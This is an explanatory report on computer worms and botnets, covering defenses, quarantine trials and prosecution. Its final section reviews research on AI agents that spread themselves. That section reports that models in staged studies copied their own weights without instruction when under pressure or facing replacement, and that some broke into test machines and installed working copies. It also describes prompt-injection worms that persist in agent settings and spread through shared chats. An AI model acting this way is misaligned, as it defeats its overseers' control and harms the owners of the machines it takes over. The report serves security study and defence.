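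That afternoon Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British security researcher, noticed that WannaCry tried to contact a long, meaningless web address that nobody had registered. He registered it for about $10 so that infected machines would contact a sinkhole, a server run by defenders to receive such traffic, and he could count them. He didn't know that each new copy of the worm checked this address and quit if it got an answer. About seven hours after the outbreak began, most new copies stopped spreading and stopped encrypting files.

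Nobody outside the group that wrote WannaCry knows why it contained this check. A common guess is that it was meant to detect researchers' test systems, which often respond to requests for any address. If so, it was a poor test, because anyone could make the address respond for the whole Internet.

The kill switch could not recover files that WannaCry had already encrypted, and it failed on some company networks where computers could reach the web only through an intermediary server. Within days, people released altered versions, including some that used a different address. Hutchins had given other owners time to install the patch, but they still had to install it themselves. In August 2018, a variant stopped production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, whose affected machines lacked the patch.

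### Cutting Conficker off from its author

Defenders used the same method deliberately against Conficker. Every day, each infected machine calculated a list of 250 web addresses and checked them for instructions. The author had to register only one of these addresses to reach the whole botnet. But researchers soon worked out the calculation, so they could register addresses first and direct them to sinkholes.

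Registering the addresses was expensive at first. According to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), a company called Support Intelligence was registering 500 a day with its own money. In January 2009 it asked for help from ICANN, which coordinates the Internet's system of names. Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the companies that manage domain endings such as .com joined the effort, which became the Conficker Working Group.

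The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day under about 110 domain endings, many of them run by individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to get the addresses blocked in over 100 countries, and some national registries refused to block names without a court order. Even so, the group had blocked all the addresses by 1 April, when the new version began checking for instructions.

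The longer list also made each address less useful to the author, because each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000. If the group missed one address, about 1% of the machines would have contacted it that day, compared with nearly all of them under the earlier versions. But the new version could also pass updates directly between infected machines, which made blocking the addresses less important.

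The author got past the group a few times. Two mistakes in March let the author move nearly a million machines to the new version. In April some of these machines received a program that sold fake antivirus software for $50 to $100. The Rendon Group found no sign of further updates after that. Nearly everyone it interviewed thought the group had succeeded in keeping the author from controlling the botnet, but this judgment comes mostly from the group's own members. The publicity may also have scared the author off, or the author may never have planned anything worse.

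### Six years of infections

Conficker kept spreading after it was cut off from its author, because each infected machine looked for others to infect without needing orders. Asghari and colleagues used sinkhole records from 2009 to 2014 to follow the botnet in 62 countries, and found that infections typically peaked around the end of 2010. By then the patch was two years old and the author had abandoned the botnet.

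Conficker declined slowly. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year, so it took about a year and a half to halve. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. In many countries Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on, so its victims were probably less likely than other people to replace or upgrade their computers.

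The defenders could not order infected machines to delete the worm, because Conficker accepted only instructions that carried its author's cryptographic signature. It also switched off automatic updates and blocked the websites of security companies, so many infected machines could not get fixes in the usual way. According to Threatpost's *Conficker Working Group*, the working group considered mailing millions of CDs that combined a removal program with songs and game demos, but rejected the idea.

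Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, set up national centers to tell Internet providers about infections and help customers clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues found that these centers had no visible effect on how fast Conficker declined. Only seven of the 62 countries in the study had such programs, so the comparison could have missed a modest benefit. Providers may also have ignored Conficker because its author no longer controlled it. That would have been a mistake, since about 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a botnet then in criminal use, also appeared in Conficker's records. A stricter day-by-day comparison gave 6%, which was still surprisingly high.

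### Takedowns of Srizbi and Emotet

The operators of other botnets tried to take back the infected machines. In November 2008 the spam botnet Srizbi lost its command servers when the company hosting them went offline. The security firm FireEye then registered the addresses that Srizbi's machines would try next. After about two weeks FireEye could no longer afford the registrations, and the operators regained control.

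Police went further against Emotet, a botnet whose operators sold other criminals access to the computers it infected. It spread mainly through e-mail attachments and could also move between computers on a company's network. In January 2021 police from eight countries seized its servers. They then used the botnet's update system to send the infected machines a program that would remove Emotet on 25 April. The Conficker group could not have done this, because Conficker accepted only updates signed by its author.

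Emotet returned in November 2021, about ten months after the seizure. The takedown had removed it from a very large number of machines, but enough of the people and code remained to rebuild it. TrickBot, a botnet run by other criminals, installed a new version of Emotet on computers it already controlled.

### Quarantine by an Internet provider

An Internet provider knows which customer is using an infected address, so it can contact a device's owner when nobody else can. It can also cut the customer off. *Internet Quarantines* (Schneier, 2010) describes a proposal by Scott Charney of Microsoft that providers isolate infected computers, clean them and then reconnect them.

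Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, tested quarantine in a randomized experiment on customers with Mirai infections at a European provider with several million customers. Quarantined customers could reach only 41 websites, such as online banks and antivirus companies, and saw a page explaining the infection and how to deal with it. A second group received the same advice only by e-mail, and the provider told a control group nothing for 14 days.

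| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine and e-mail | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| E-mail only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

E-mail made no detectable difference. Only half of the e-mailed customers the researchers later interviewed remembered receiving the message. Quarantine clearly helped, since only three quarantined customers were still infected after two weeks, compared with 11 in the control group. But the groups were so small that, by a standard approximation, the true difference in the share of customers no longer infected could be anywhere from about 3 to 33 percentage points.

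Many customers misunderstood the problem but still solved it. About a third of those in quarantine said they had run antivirus software on their computer, which does nothing for an infected camera. But about 40% also disconnected a device, and one customer claimed to have thrown theirs in the trash. Disconnecting the device worked even if the customer did not know what was wrong with it.

Quarantined customers could release themselves by filling out a form. In an earlier study of 1,736 quarantines by a provider, mostly for other kinds of infection, Çetin, Altena and colleagues found that 71% of the customers who released themselves had removed the infection during their first quarantine, even though the option might have tempted them to skip the clean-up.

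Quarantine is expensive for the provider, and much of the benefit goes to other people. About half of the quarantined Mirai customers called the help desk, and a few threatened to cancel their contracts. Some who ran small businesses from home could not work. The reports the provider relied on also identified only about a tenth of the infected addresses that a network telescope detected each day.

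### Why most Mirai infections cleared unaided

Three-quarters of the control group got rid of Mirai within two weeks without being told they had it. Some probably did so by turning off their devices, which removed Mirai. About 37% of the group's infections disappeared within an hour. On the provider's business network, where customers probably left more devices running all the time, only 58% cleared within two weeks, and the median infection lasted more than eight days.

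Restarting alone should not have kept the devices clean, though. When the researchers cleaned seven vulnerable devices in a laboratory and reconnected them, Mirai reinfected six in an average of 48 minutes. The seventh, a camera, refused all logins for 30 minutes after each wrong password. If the customers' devices had been equally exposed, they should have been reinfected almost immediately.

But the researchers counted a customer as clean only if no sign of Mirai reappeared for another 21 days. In a separate group of 97 quarantined customers, only five were reinfected in the following five months. Some owners may have left the device unplugged, or reset a router so that strangers could no longer reach the devices behind it. Another malicious program might have taken over a device and shut Mirai out, making the device only look clean. Çetin and colleagues considered several such explanations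 and found none of them satisfactory.

The high natural clean-up rate can make other campaigns look more effective than they were. A provider that e-mailed everyone and then found 77% of the devices clean might have called its campaign a success, although almost as many would have been cleaned without it.

### Which measures worked during an outbreak

Whether people could stop an outbreak depended mostly on how much time they had. University staff could contain the Morris worm over two days, and antivirus updates could reduce the later spread of ILOVEYOU, but Slammer and Witty had nearly finished spreading within an hour. By then, people could only clean up and patch the remaining machines.

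Quarantine can stop a worm only if it clears infections faster than new ones appear. At the trial's rate, which cleared half of the infections in 26 hours, it could stop a worm that doubles every two days, provided that the provider detected every infection at once. Code Red doubled in about 23 minutes, so quarantine would have had to work almost 70 times faster to stop it. Even at the trial's rate, quarantine could have reduced the number of machines still infected when the worm returned in August.

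Patches and safer defaults helped mainly before an outbreak, by leaving the next worm fewer machines to infect. Sinkholes and takedowns could interrupt a botnet already operating, but they mainly stopped its operator from using it. Among the fast worms, only WannaCry clearly stopped because of something a defender did during the outbreak, and that depended on a check its creators had put in the code.

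## Did prosecution deter the authors?

Courts convicted most of the worm and botnet authors whom investigators identified, but many of the largest outbreaks led to no charges. Sentences ranged from community service to almost five years in prison. The best evidence on deterrence comes from a related trade, websites that sell attacks for a few dollars. Publicized sentences had no consistent effect on the number of those attacks.

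### How investigators found the authors

| Author | Charge | What identified the author | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Morris (Morris worm) | Unauthorized access causing loss | A friend's slip to a newspaper | 3 years' probation, 400 hours of community service, $10,050 fine |
| David Smith (Melissa) | Spreading a virus with intent to cause damage | A tip from America Online | 20 months in prison, $5,000 fine |
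| Onel de Guzman (ILOVEYOU) | Theft and misuse of access devices | His telephone line and his thesis proposal | Charges dismissed |
| Jan de Wit (Anna Kournikova) | Spreading data with intent to cause damage | His own confession | 150 hours of community service |
| Jeffrey Parson (a Blaster variant) | Intentionally damaging computers | A website registered in his name | 18 months in prison |
| Sven Jaschan (Netsky, Sasser) | Computer sabotage | Informants who wanted a reward | 21 months, suspended |
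| Jeanson Ancheta (botnet rental) | Conspiracy, computer damage and fraud | Unclear, though he advertised in a public chat channel | 57 months in prison |
| Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman (Mirai) | Conspiracy to damage computers | Links between their online names and real ones | 5 years' probation and 2,500 hours of community service each |

Most of these people revealed their own identities or were exposed by someone they knew. A friend of Morris called The New York Times to say that the worm's author had meant no harm, and accidentally revealed Morris's initials. Parson, an 18-year-old from Minnesota, altered Blaster so that infected computers contacted his own website. Whoever wrote the original Blaster left no such clue and remains unidentified.

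Police arrested Smith six days after Melissa appeared. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator of Melissa Computer Virus Sentenced to 20 Months in Federal Prison* (2002) explains that the sentencing guidelines called for 46 to 57 months, but the judge reduced this to 20 because Smith had helped with other investigations. Court papers released later showed that Smith had given the FBI information about de Wit. According to a report on Information Security News, a state court also sentenced Smith to ten years, but under his plea agreement that sentence ended when he left federal prison.

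Microsoft set up a $5 million reward fund in November 2003. The following May, acquaintances of Jaschan asked the company whether it would pay for the name of Sasser's author. Two informants shared $250,000 after his conviction. The court tried Jaschan as a minor because he had been 17 when he wrote the worm.

Jha may have published Mirai's code because he was afraid of arrest. *Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, says he apparently wanted an excuse for having a copy. If so, the threat of prosecution helped create the later Mirai botnets. Publishing the code didn't protect him. Brian Krebs, whose site Mirai had attacked, publicly named Jha and White in January 2017.

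The three Mirai authors avoided prison because they helped the FBI investigate other suspects and helped companies deal with attacks. Jha's second sentence, for attacking Rutgers University, included six months of home confinement and $8.6 million in restitution. Other botnet operators went to prison. Christopher Maxwell, whose botnet disrupted the Seattle hospital, got 37 months, and Daniel Kaye got 32 months in Britain for attacking Lonestar Cell.

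### The Morris ruling on accidental harm

Morris appealed, arguing that he had never meant to stop anyone from using a computer. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as amended in 1986, punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorization and thereby damaged data or blocked its use, if the loss reached $1,000. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access. He could cite a House committee report that called the offense "malicious damage".

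The Second Circuit rejected this argument, mainly because of how Congress had reworded the law. The 1984 version put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage. The 1986 version used "intentionally" instead, and put it only before the access. The judges concluded that prosecutors had to prove that Morris meant to enter the computers, but not that he meant to disrupt them.

Morris also argued that he had only exceeded the access he already had. He could lawfully use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and from there he could send mail to other machines. The court answered that he had used sendmail and finger as hidden ways into other computers, not to send mail or look up users. His worm also guessed passwords on machines where he had no account.

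Under this ruling, a programming error was no defense for someone who deliberately sent a worm into other people's computers. Morris was guilty even if his misjudged one-in-seven rule caused all the overloading.

The ruling did not cover every accident, though. Congress had chosen the word "intentionally" to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access, so someone whose test worm escaped from a private network would have had a much stronger defense than Morris, even if that worm did more damage.

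Congress has since divided the offense into levels. A first offender now faces up to ten years in prison for causing damage on purpose, up to five for causing it recklessly, and usually no more than one if the damage was neither intentional nor reckless. At every level, prosecutors still must show that the person deliberately entered the computer or sent the harmful code.

### New laws after ILOVEYOU

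Philippine investigators found de Guzman within days but could not convict him. Internet providers traced the worm to a telephone line in his apartment, and his professors noticed that the worm resembled his rejected thesis, according to CBS News' *Love Bug Suspect Off The Hook*. When agents raided the apartment on 8 May 2000, they found 17 diskettes but no computer. He admitted in the BBC's *Love Bug's creator tracked down to repair shop in Manila* that his mother had hidden his equipment.

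The Philippines had no law specifically against computer crime, so investigators tried a 1998 law on the fraudulent use of "access devices", such as credit card numbers and passwords. It carried a penalty of up to 20 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Philippine Law Not Applicable in 'Love Bug' Case, Official Rules*. But a justice official decided the law did not cover hackers, because they wanted to destroy files, not defraud anyone, according to a news report on Information Security News. De Guzman later contradicted this by saying he was after passwords.

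Prosecutors dismissed all the charges in August 2000. They also found too little evidence for the charge of theft, so he might not have been convicted even under a suitable law. In September, investigators asked for the charges to be revived, but nobody was ever prosecuted for the worm.

The government closed the legal gap less than six weeks after the outbreak. The Official Gazette's *Republic Act No. 8792* (2000) is dated 14 June. Section 33, reproduced in *Final Provisions (Part V)*, covers hacking, including the introduction of viruses, and sets a minimum fine of 100,000 pesos, then about $2,300. The law did not exist when de Guzman released the worm, so it could not apply to him. A broader cybercrime law followed in 2012, covering reckless as well as intentional damage to data.

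A gap in one country's law can also protect an author from prosecution abroad, since extradition usually requires the act to be a crime in both countries. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which opened for signature in November 2001, addresses this by requiring its members to outlaw acts such as unauthorized access and intentional damage to data. It also requires them to help one another with investigations.

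The Philippines joined the Convention on Cybercrime in 2018, and Papua New Guinea became its 82nd member in May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Papua New Guinea becomes the 82nd Party to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws* states that about 85% of countries, members and non-members together, have drawn on the convention in writing their own laws. But Russia and China have not joined, and a law doesn't ensure that police can identify an author or that a government will extradite one.

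### The authors nobody found

A person deciding whether to release a worm had good reason to think the risk of prison was low. Eleven of the best-known outbreaks between 1988 and 2008 were the Morris worm, Melissa, ILOVEYOU, Code Red, Slammer, Blaster, Sobig, MyDoom, Sasser, Witty and Conficker. Investigators publicly identified the author in only four of these cases, and courts convicted three of the four. These shares would vary with the outbreaks selected.

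Rewards rarely helped. Microsoft offered $250,000 each for information on who wrote Blaster, Sobig, MyDoom and Conficker, but none of the offers led to the conviction of a worm's original author. The reward worked in Jaschan's case because other people knew what he had done. An author who told nobody and had no customers was much harder to find.

Punishment also came slowly. The judge who sentenced Smith in May 2002 said prison was needed to deter others, according to The Irish Times' *Creator of Melissa virus jailed for 20 months*. By then Melissa was three years old, and ILOVEYOU, the Anna Kournikova worm and Code Red had come out. Sobig, Blaster and MyDoom followed within two years.

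These later outbreaks show that the threat of prison did not stop everyone. The number of people it did stop is unknown, because someone who decides against releasing a worm leaves no record.

### Evidence from attack-for-hire services

Researchers can measure deterrence better for "booters", websites that flood a target with junk traffic for a fee. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20, and many customers are teenagers. These services carry out many thousands of attacks a week, so researchers can check whether the number changes after an arrest or a sentence.

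Collier and colleagues counted attacks from June 2016 to April 2019 using machines that attackers had unknowingly drawn into them. They estimated the expected number of attacks from the long-term trend and the time of year, and found five periods when the count was well below it.

| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| The forum HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
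| Sentence in the case of vDOS, a booter, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Jha's second sentence and other events, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

Two of the five declines, including the deepest, coincided with sentences. But other events around Jha's sentencing may have contributed, and sentences for people behind three other booters in the same period had no significant effect. Collier and colleagues therefore concluded that publicized court cases did not reliably reduce attacks. They matched events to declines they had already found in the data, so some of the matches could be coincidences.

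A cheap advertising campaign may have worked better than the trials. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements that warned young people searching for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. The number of attacks on British targets stopped growing, while the number on American targets continued to rise. Collier and colleagues doubt that fear of punishment explains this. They think the advertisements undermined a common belief among booter users that the attacks were harmless and practically legal.

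The comparison was not a randomized experiment, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe later had mixed results, according to *Assessing the Aftermath* by Vu, Kristoff and colleagues. They studied a larger police operation that seized 49 booter addresses in December 2022 and 13 more in May 2023. The police also set up fake booters to make customers distrust the real ones. The first round of seizures reduced attacks by 20–40% for at most about six weeks. The second had little effect, and every booter it hit returned, typically within two days.

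The operation changed some people's minds. Forum users discussed the risk of arrest more seriously than they had five years earlier, and 23 of the 48 booters seized in the first round never came back. But the number of attacks recovered, probably because new services replaced those that closed or customers found other ways to attack.

These findings apply only loosely to worms, because writing a worm takes more skill than buying a booter attack. Preventing serious harm through deterrence is also harder with worms, because one release can cause a large outbreak. Suppose 100 people could each release a worm, and each has an independent 5% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one release is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. If the threat of prison halves each person's chance, the expected number of releases falls from five to 2.5, but the chance of at least one is still 92%.

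### Fear of prison and the pull of a career

Several authors found legal work after releasing their worms, and some received job offers because of them. Morris was working at MIT by 2001, according to eWeek. The German security company Securepoint hired Jaschan before his trial. Samy Kamkar received three years' probation for his MySpace worm and became a well-known security researcher. De Guzman told reporters that employers at home and abroad had flooded him with job offers, according to a Reuters report posted on Information Security News, but two decades later he was repairing phones.

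A good job can keep a programmer from releasing worms even if there is no risk of arrest, because it gives skilled people something to lose and a legal way to use their abilities. The threat of punishment could also deter someone with few skills and no prospect of such a job, like a teenager using a worm kit. Job offers to notorious worm authors could encourage imitators if releasing a destructive worm looked like a good way to get hired.

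Fear of the police and the prospect of other work both seem to have influenced the booter operators who quit after the 2022 seizures. Vu and colleagues quote messages from one who called the income risky because of police action and another who offered to do programming work, promising that small projects would be "very cheap".

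## How far can AI agents spread themselves?

An ordinary worm breaks into machines using methods its programmer chose before release, but an AI agent can work out a way into each machine it reaches. In laboratory tests, such agents have broken into computers and installed copies of themselves, which then did the same, in one case for seven generations. The targets were easy and undefended. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has not yet seen a fully self-replicating agent outside controlled tests, according to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*.

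An agent consists of a model, a harness and a prompt. The model's weights are the numbers set during its training. The harness is ordinary software that connects the model to tools, and the prompt is the model's written instructions. Some attacks spread only a prompt, which passes between AI assistants that are already running. In others, an agent breaks into a machine and copies its harness and prompt there, but keeps using a model that runs elsewhere. A weight-based replicator also copies or downloads the model onto the machines it infects and runs it there.

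The weights of an AI model can take up more than two million times as much space as the text files that define an agent. The forum post *Personality Self-Replicators* puts those files at about 50 kilobytes for an agent on OpenClaw, a popular open-source platform. The weights in one 2026 test came to about 119 gigabytes, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. An agent that copies only its text files has much less to transfer, but it then depends on whoever runs the model. According to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*, Anthropic has warned of agents that would steal people's login details for commercial AI services. A provider that noticed could cancel the stolen account and cut off every copy that used it.

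### Prompts that pass between assistants

Morris II, a 2024 experiment named after the 1988 worm, spread a malicious prompt among AI e-mail assistants. The prompt caused an assistant to copy it into outgoing messages, which other assistants could then read. It affected an assistant only as long as the assistant kept retrieving the infected message.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a more persistent attack, first known as ClawWorm, on OpenClaw, a platform whose agents can run commands on their owners' computers and take part in group chats. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. A single message persuades an agent to write malicious text into its own settings, which it reads every time it starts. The agent then carries out the payload and passes the text to other agents it meets in shared chats.

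The researchers ran 2,250 trials on a private network, using five language models, three ways of delivering the text and three payloads. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials. The success rate was highest, at 82%, when an infected agent recommended a malicious add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace. All five models were vulnerable to this method, though some often blocked the payload in other trials. Like Shai-Hulud, the attack exploits people's habit of installing shared software without checking it.

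The longest chains of infection ran through five agents. They broke mainly because the models reworded the text as they passed it on, until it no longer worked. An ordinary worm avoids this problem because it copies itself exactly. But an outbreak can continue after one chain breaks if each infected agent infects more than one other on average. If 63% of attempts succeed, an agent has to approach only two others to reach that average, and in a busy group chat it could approach dozens.

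OpenClaw could already stop the attack completely by running the agent in isolation from the rest of the computer. Zhang and colleagues found that none of the publicly visible configurations they examined had the relevant controls switched on. The attack also worked on Hermes Agent, a platform that other developers had built independently. It therefore seems to exploit a weakness the two systems share, in that their agents give a stranger's message much the same weight as their owner's instructions.

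### Early tests of copying

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues gave an early definition of "autonomous replication and adaptation" as the ability to acquire resources, make copies and adapt to new challenges. Researchers first tested these abilities one at a time. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks cover obtaining resources, copying weights out of a developer's systems, installing them on a new machine and staying there. The researchers found that the five models they tested posed no credible threat, but that models were improving rapidly. In a blog post, AISI wrote that models were good at obtaining computers but struggled to install themselves and keep their access.

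*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups. A model had ten attempts at each task and needed only one to work, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. A model that succeeds in 7% of its attempts has about an even chance of at least one success in ten.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether an AI model could copy itself. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that a Llama model from Meta produced a working copy in five of ten trials and a Qwen model from Alibaba in nine of ten. In a later test, a smaller Qwen model succeeded in 70% of attempts. The researchers had told the models to copy themselves and given them suitable tools. The models also had direct access to the place where the copy would run, so they didn't need to break in, and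 the tests didn't show whether they could spread.

In staged tests, some models have tried to copy themselves without being told to. Air and colleagues cite a study in which more than half of the models tested tried this when they were under pressure while managing a group of computers. In another study, some models tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that their developers planned to replace them. A careless user could create a similar situation by giving an agent a demanding task and control over several machines.

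### From 6% to 81%

In May 2026 Air and colleagues, at Palisade Research, published the first test that combined breaking into a machine with copying. An agent had to find a security hole in a website on another machine, obtain login details, and install a model and harness there. The researchers counted an attempt as successful only if the new copy answered a query. The table shows results for the first target. The last column also counts refusals as failures.

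| Model | Successes in runs without a refusal | Success rate if refusals count |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
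| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% between models released nine months apart, a change far too large to be chance, even with so few runs. Refusals made a big difference for some models, but they are a weak barrier in open-weight ones. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that almost any published method for removing a model's safeguards works.

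Only the Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models' weights are on servers that their developers control, so the researchers gave those models Qwen's weights to install instead.

Breaking in was easier than copying the model. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64% of its runs but produced a working copy in only 19%. Many runs failed because the part of the agent that handled copying could not find the model's files. The later Claude models therefore improved mostly at moving files and getting software to run.

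A worm also needs its copies to make further copies. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. Each step had a different kind of security hole. If every copy had only one attempt, about one chain in 1,000 would complete all three steps (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06). An agent that could try again after a failure would do much better.

The researchers also ran a chain across rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the Canadian machine. The model broke into the next machine, installed its own weights, passed on the prompt and started the copy, which did the same. Three new copies were running after 2 hours and 41 minutes. However, the researchers had given each machine a fixed name that pointed to the next target, and every target had one easily exploited hole and no additional defenses.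 A single completed chain shows that such spread is possible but doesn't establish how often it would work.

In a few runs, without anyone suggesting it, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, instead of copying them from the machine it was on. This means the infected machine doesn't have to send out a huge file, but the agent depends on a company that could notice and block the download. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who has built AI systems, told Live Science that the result was "more a worm with a planner attached".

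AI developers have given replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic once listed it as a trigger for stricter safeguards but dropped it from the 2026 version of its rules, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays releases.

### The Toronto worm

The Palisade agents attacked one prepared website after another. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, instead gave an agent an isolated imitation of a whole company network to explore. It had 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. Each machine had a common weakness, such as an unpatched flaw or a reused password. The researchers gave the worm no information about which machine had which weakness.

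The worm used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. When it took over a machine with a GPU, it installed a copy of the model. On weaker machines it installed only the harness, which sent queries to an infected machine with a GPU. The worm could therefore spread to a device too weak to run the model, such as a camera, as long as it also controlled a few machines with GPUs.

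In 15 seven-day runs, the worm broke into an average of 23.1 machines and put working copies on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest line of descent was seven generations. The paper also states that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%. The worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses on average, and 73.8% matches the share of those that it exploited.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that a full attack by the worm succeeded about 37% of the time. The worm made up for failed attacks by trying again. If each attempt had an independent 37% chance, the probability of at least one success would be 60% after two attempts and 75% after three. Real attempts are not independent, since a machine that resists one attack may resist the next for the same reason, but the worm could also change its approach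 after a failure.

Guan and colleagues write on the project's website that the worm took about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of queries to the AI model. In the epidemic model, the ratio of infected to uninfected machines doubles at regular intervals. With one infected machine among 33, the ratio starts at 1 to 32 and takes five doublings to reach 1 to 1. The worm's doubling time was therefore about one day, compared with about 23 minutes for Code Red.

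At that rate, there would have been four infected machines for every uninfected one after seven days, or 80% infected. The worm averaged only 62%, so it slowed down more than the model predicts. Some machines were probably too difficult for it to infect, whereas the model assumes that all machines are equally vulnerable.

Most worryingly, the worm exploited three security holes that became public in 2026, after its model's training had ended, by reading the public warnings about them. According to the paper, it could use a new warning within hours. Witty, the fastest of the older worms in this respect, took about a day. An agent that reads warnings by itself could attempt this for every new hole, including those too obscure to interest a human author. The worm did not find unknown holes, though, and a fully patched machine with good passwords would have given it few ways in.

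Guan and colleagues emphasize that the victims' machines do the computing, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing. The same was true of Slammer. But now it also costs the attacker nothing to tailor the attack to each machine, which previously took an expert's time.

The test favored the worm in two ways. Every machine could contact every other, which many company networks prevent, and nobody tried to stop the worm during the seven days. The test was also harder than a real attack in one way, because the researchers gave the worm no means of hiding. They have not published its code or named the model, so others cannot easily repeat the experiment. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who was not directly involved in the study, called it a "wake-up call" in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*.

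### Anthropic's television boxes

Both tests relied on machines with powerful GPUs, which few homes have. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published a study of whether an AI worm could work without them, on the kind of cheap device that Mirai and Kimwolf infected. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes three main experiments, which tested different parts of the problem.

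First, the researchers connected 15 unbranded Android television boxes, costing about $55 each, and split one model, Gemma4-26B-A4B, among them. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second.

Second, they tested whether a small model could get itself running on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B managed this on eight of nine types, ranging from small developer boards to Mac computers and server chips. Copies also did better when they inherited notes from earlier attempts. Scripps News reports that their success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The model's weights stayed the same, so the improvement came from the notes rather than from changes to the model itself.

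In the third experiment, an agent had to spread through eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. Breaking in was trivial because the researchers had left a maintenance connection open without a password. The simulated devices could not hold GLM-5.2, so it ran on a separate server throughout and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device it reached.

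GLM-5.2 could complete the whole sequence but was far too large to run on cheap devices. The models that could run on those devices could not reliably complete the sequence, and none of the other open-weight models tested finished it without GLM-5.2 directing them. Some could ask a larger model for help but did not use that option well.

Speed is another obstacle. Ordinary malware can start running within seconds of breaking into a device, but Anthropic estimates that setting up a model on a new device, at the rate the television boxes achieved, would take 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma4-26B-A4B. Gemma's rate was 0.39 tokens per second, so its estimate corresponds to about 100,000 to 210,000 tokens.

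Tom's Hardware calculated that agents would need about 6,300 years of combined work to infect two million devices, even at 28 hours per device. This total makes the threat look more remote than it is, because the copies would work at the same time. Going from one device to two million takes 21 doublings. If each copy set up another every 28 hours and none were lost, that would take about 25 days. At 150 hours per copy, it would take just over four months.

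In the quarantine trial, however, half of the Mirai infections that customers were not warned about were gone within 66 hours. If AI worms on cheap devices disappeared as quickly, most copies that needed 71 hours or more to set up a successor would be gone before they finished. An agent that needed 28 hours would have a better chance. These figures are only a rough guide, because television boxes may stay on for longer than cameras or routers, and a worm could try to survive a restart.

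Anthropic also estimated the computing power of a very large botnet. Two million devices, about as many as Kimwolf infected, could run 133,000 copies of Gemma if 15 devices shared each copy. Together, the copies would match about 40 H100s, which are data-center GPUs made by Nvidia. That implies about 52,000 tokens per second in total, or 1,300 per H100. The true output would probably be lower, because the 15 boxes in the test shared a local network, and boxes in different homes would have to exchange data over slower connections.

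The computing power of forty GPUs is little to gain from infecting two million devices. Kimwolf's operators could already use that many devices for record-breaking attacks without any AI. An attacker would gain more from using a model to decide how to enter unfamiliar devices than from using infected devices for computing power, and the model could run on one rented server.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

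Anthropic projects that a model with 30 billion parameters or fewer could match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026. It based this on how quickly small models have improved on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* adds that Anthropic expects small weight-based replicators to follow soon after.

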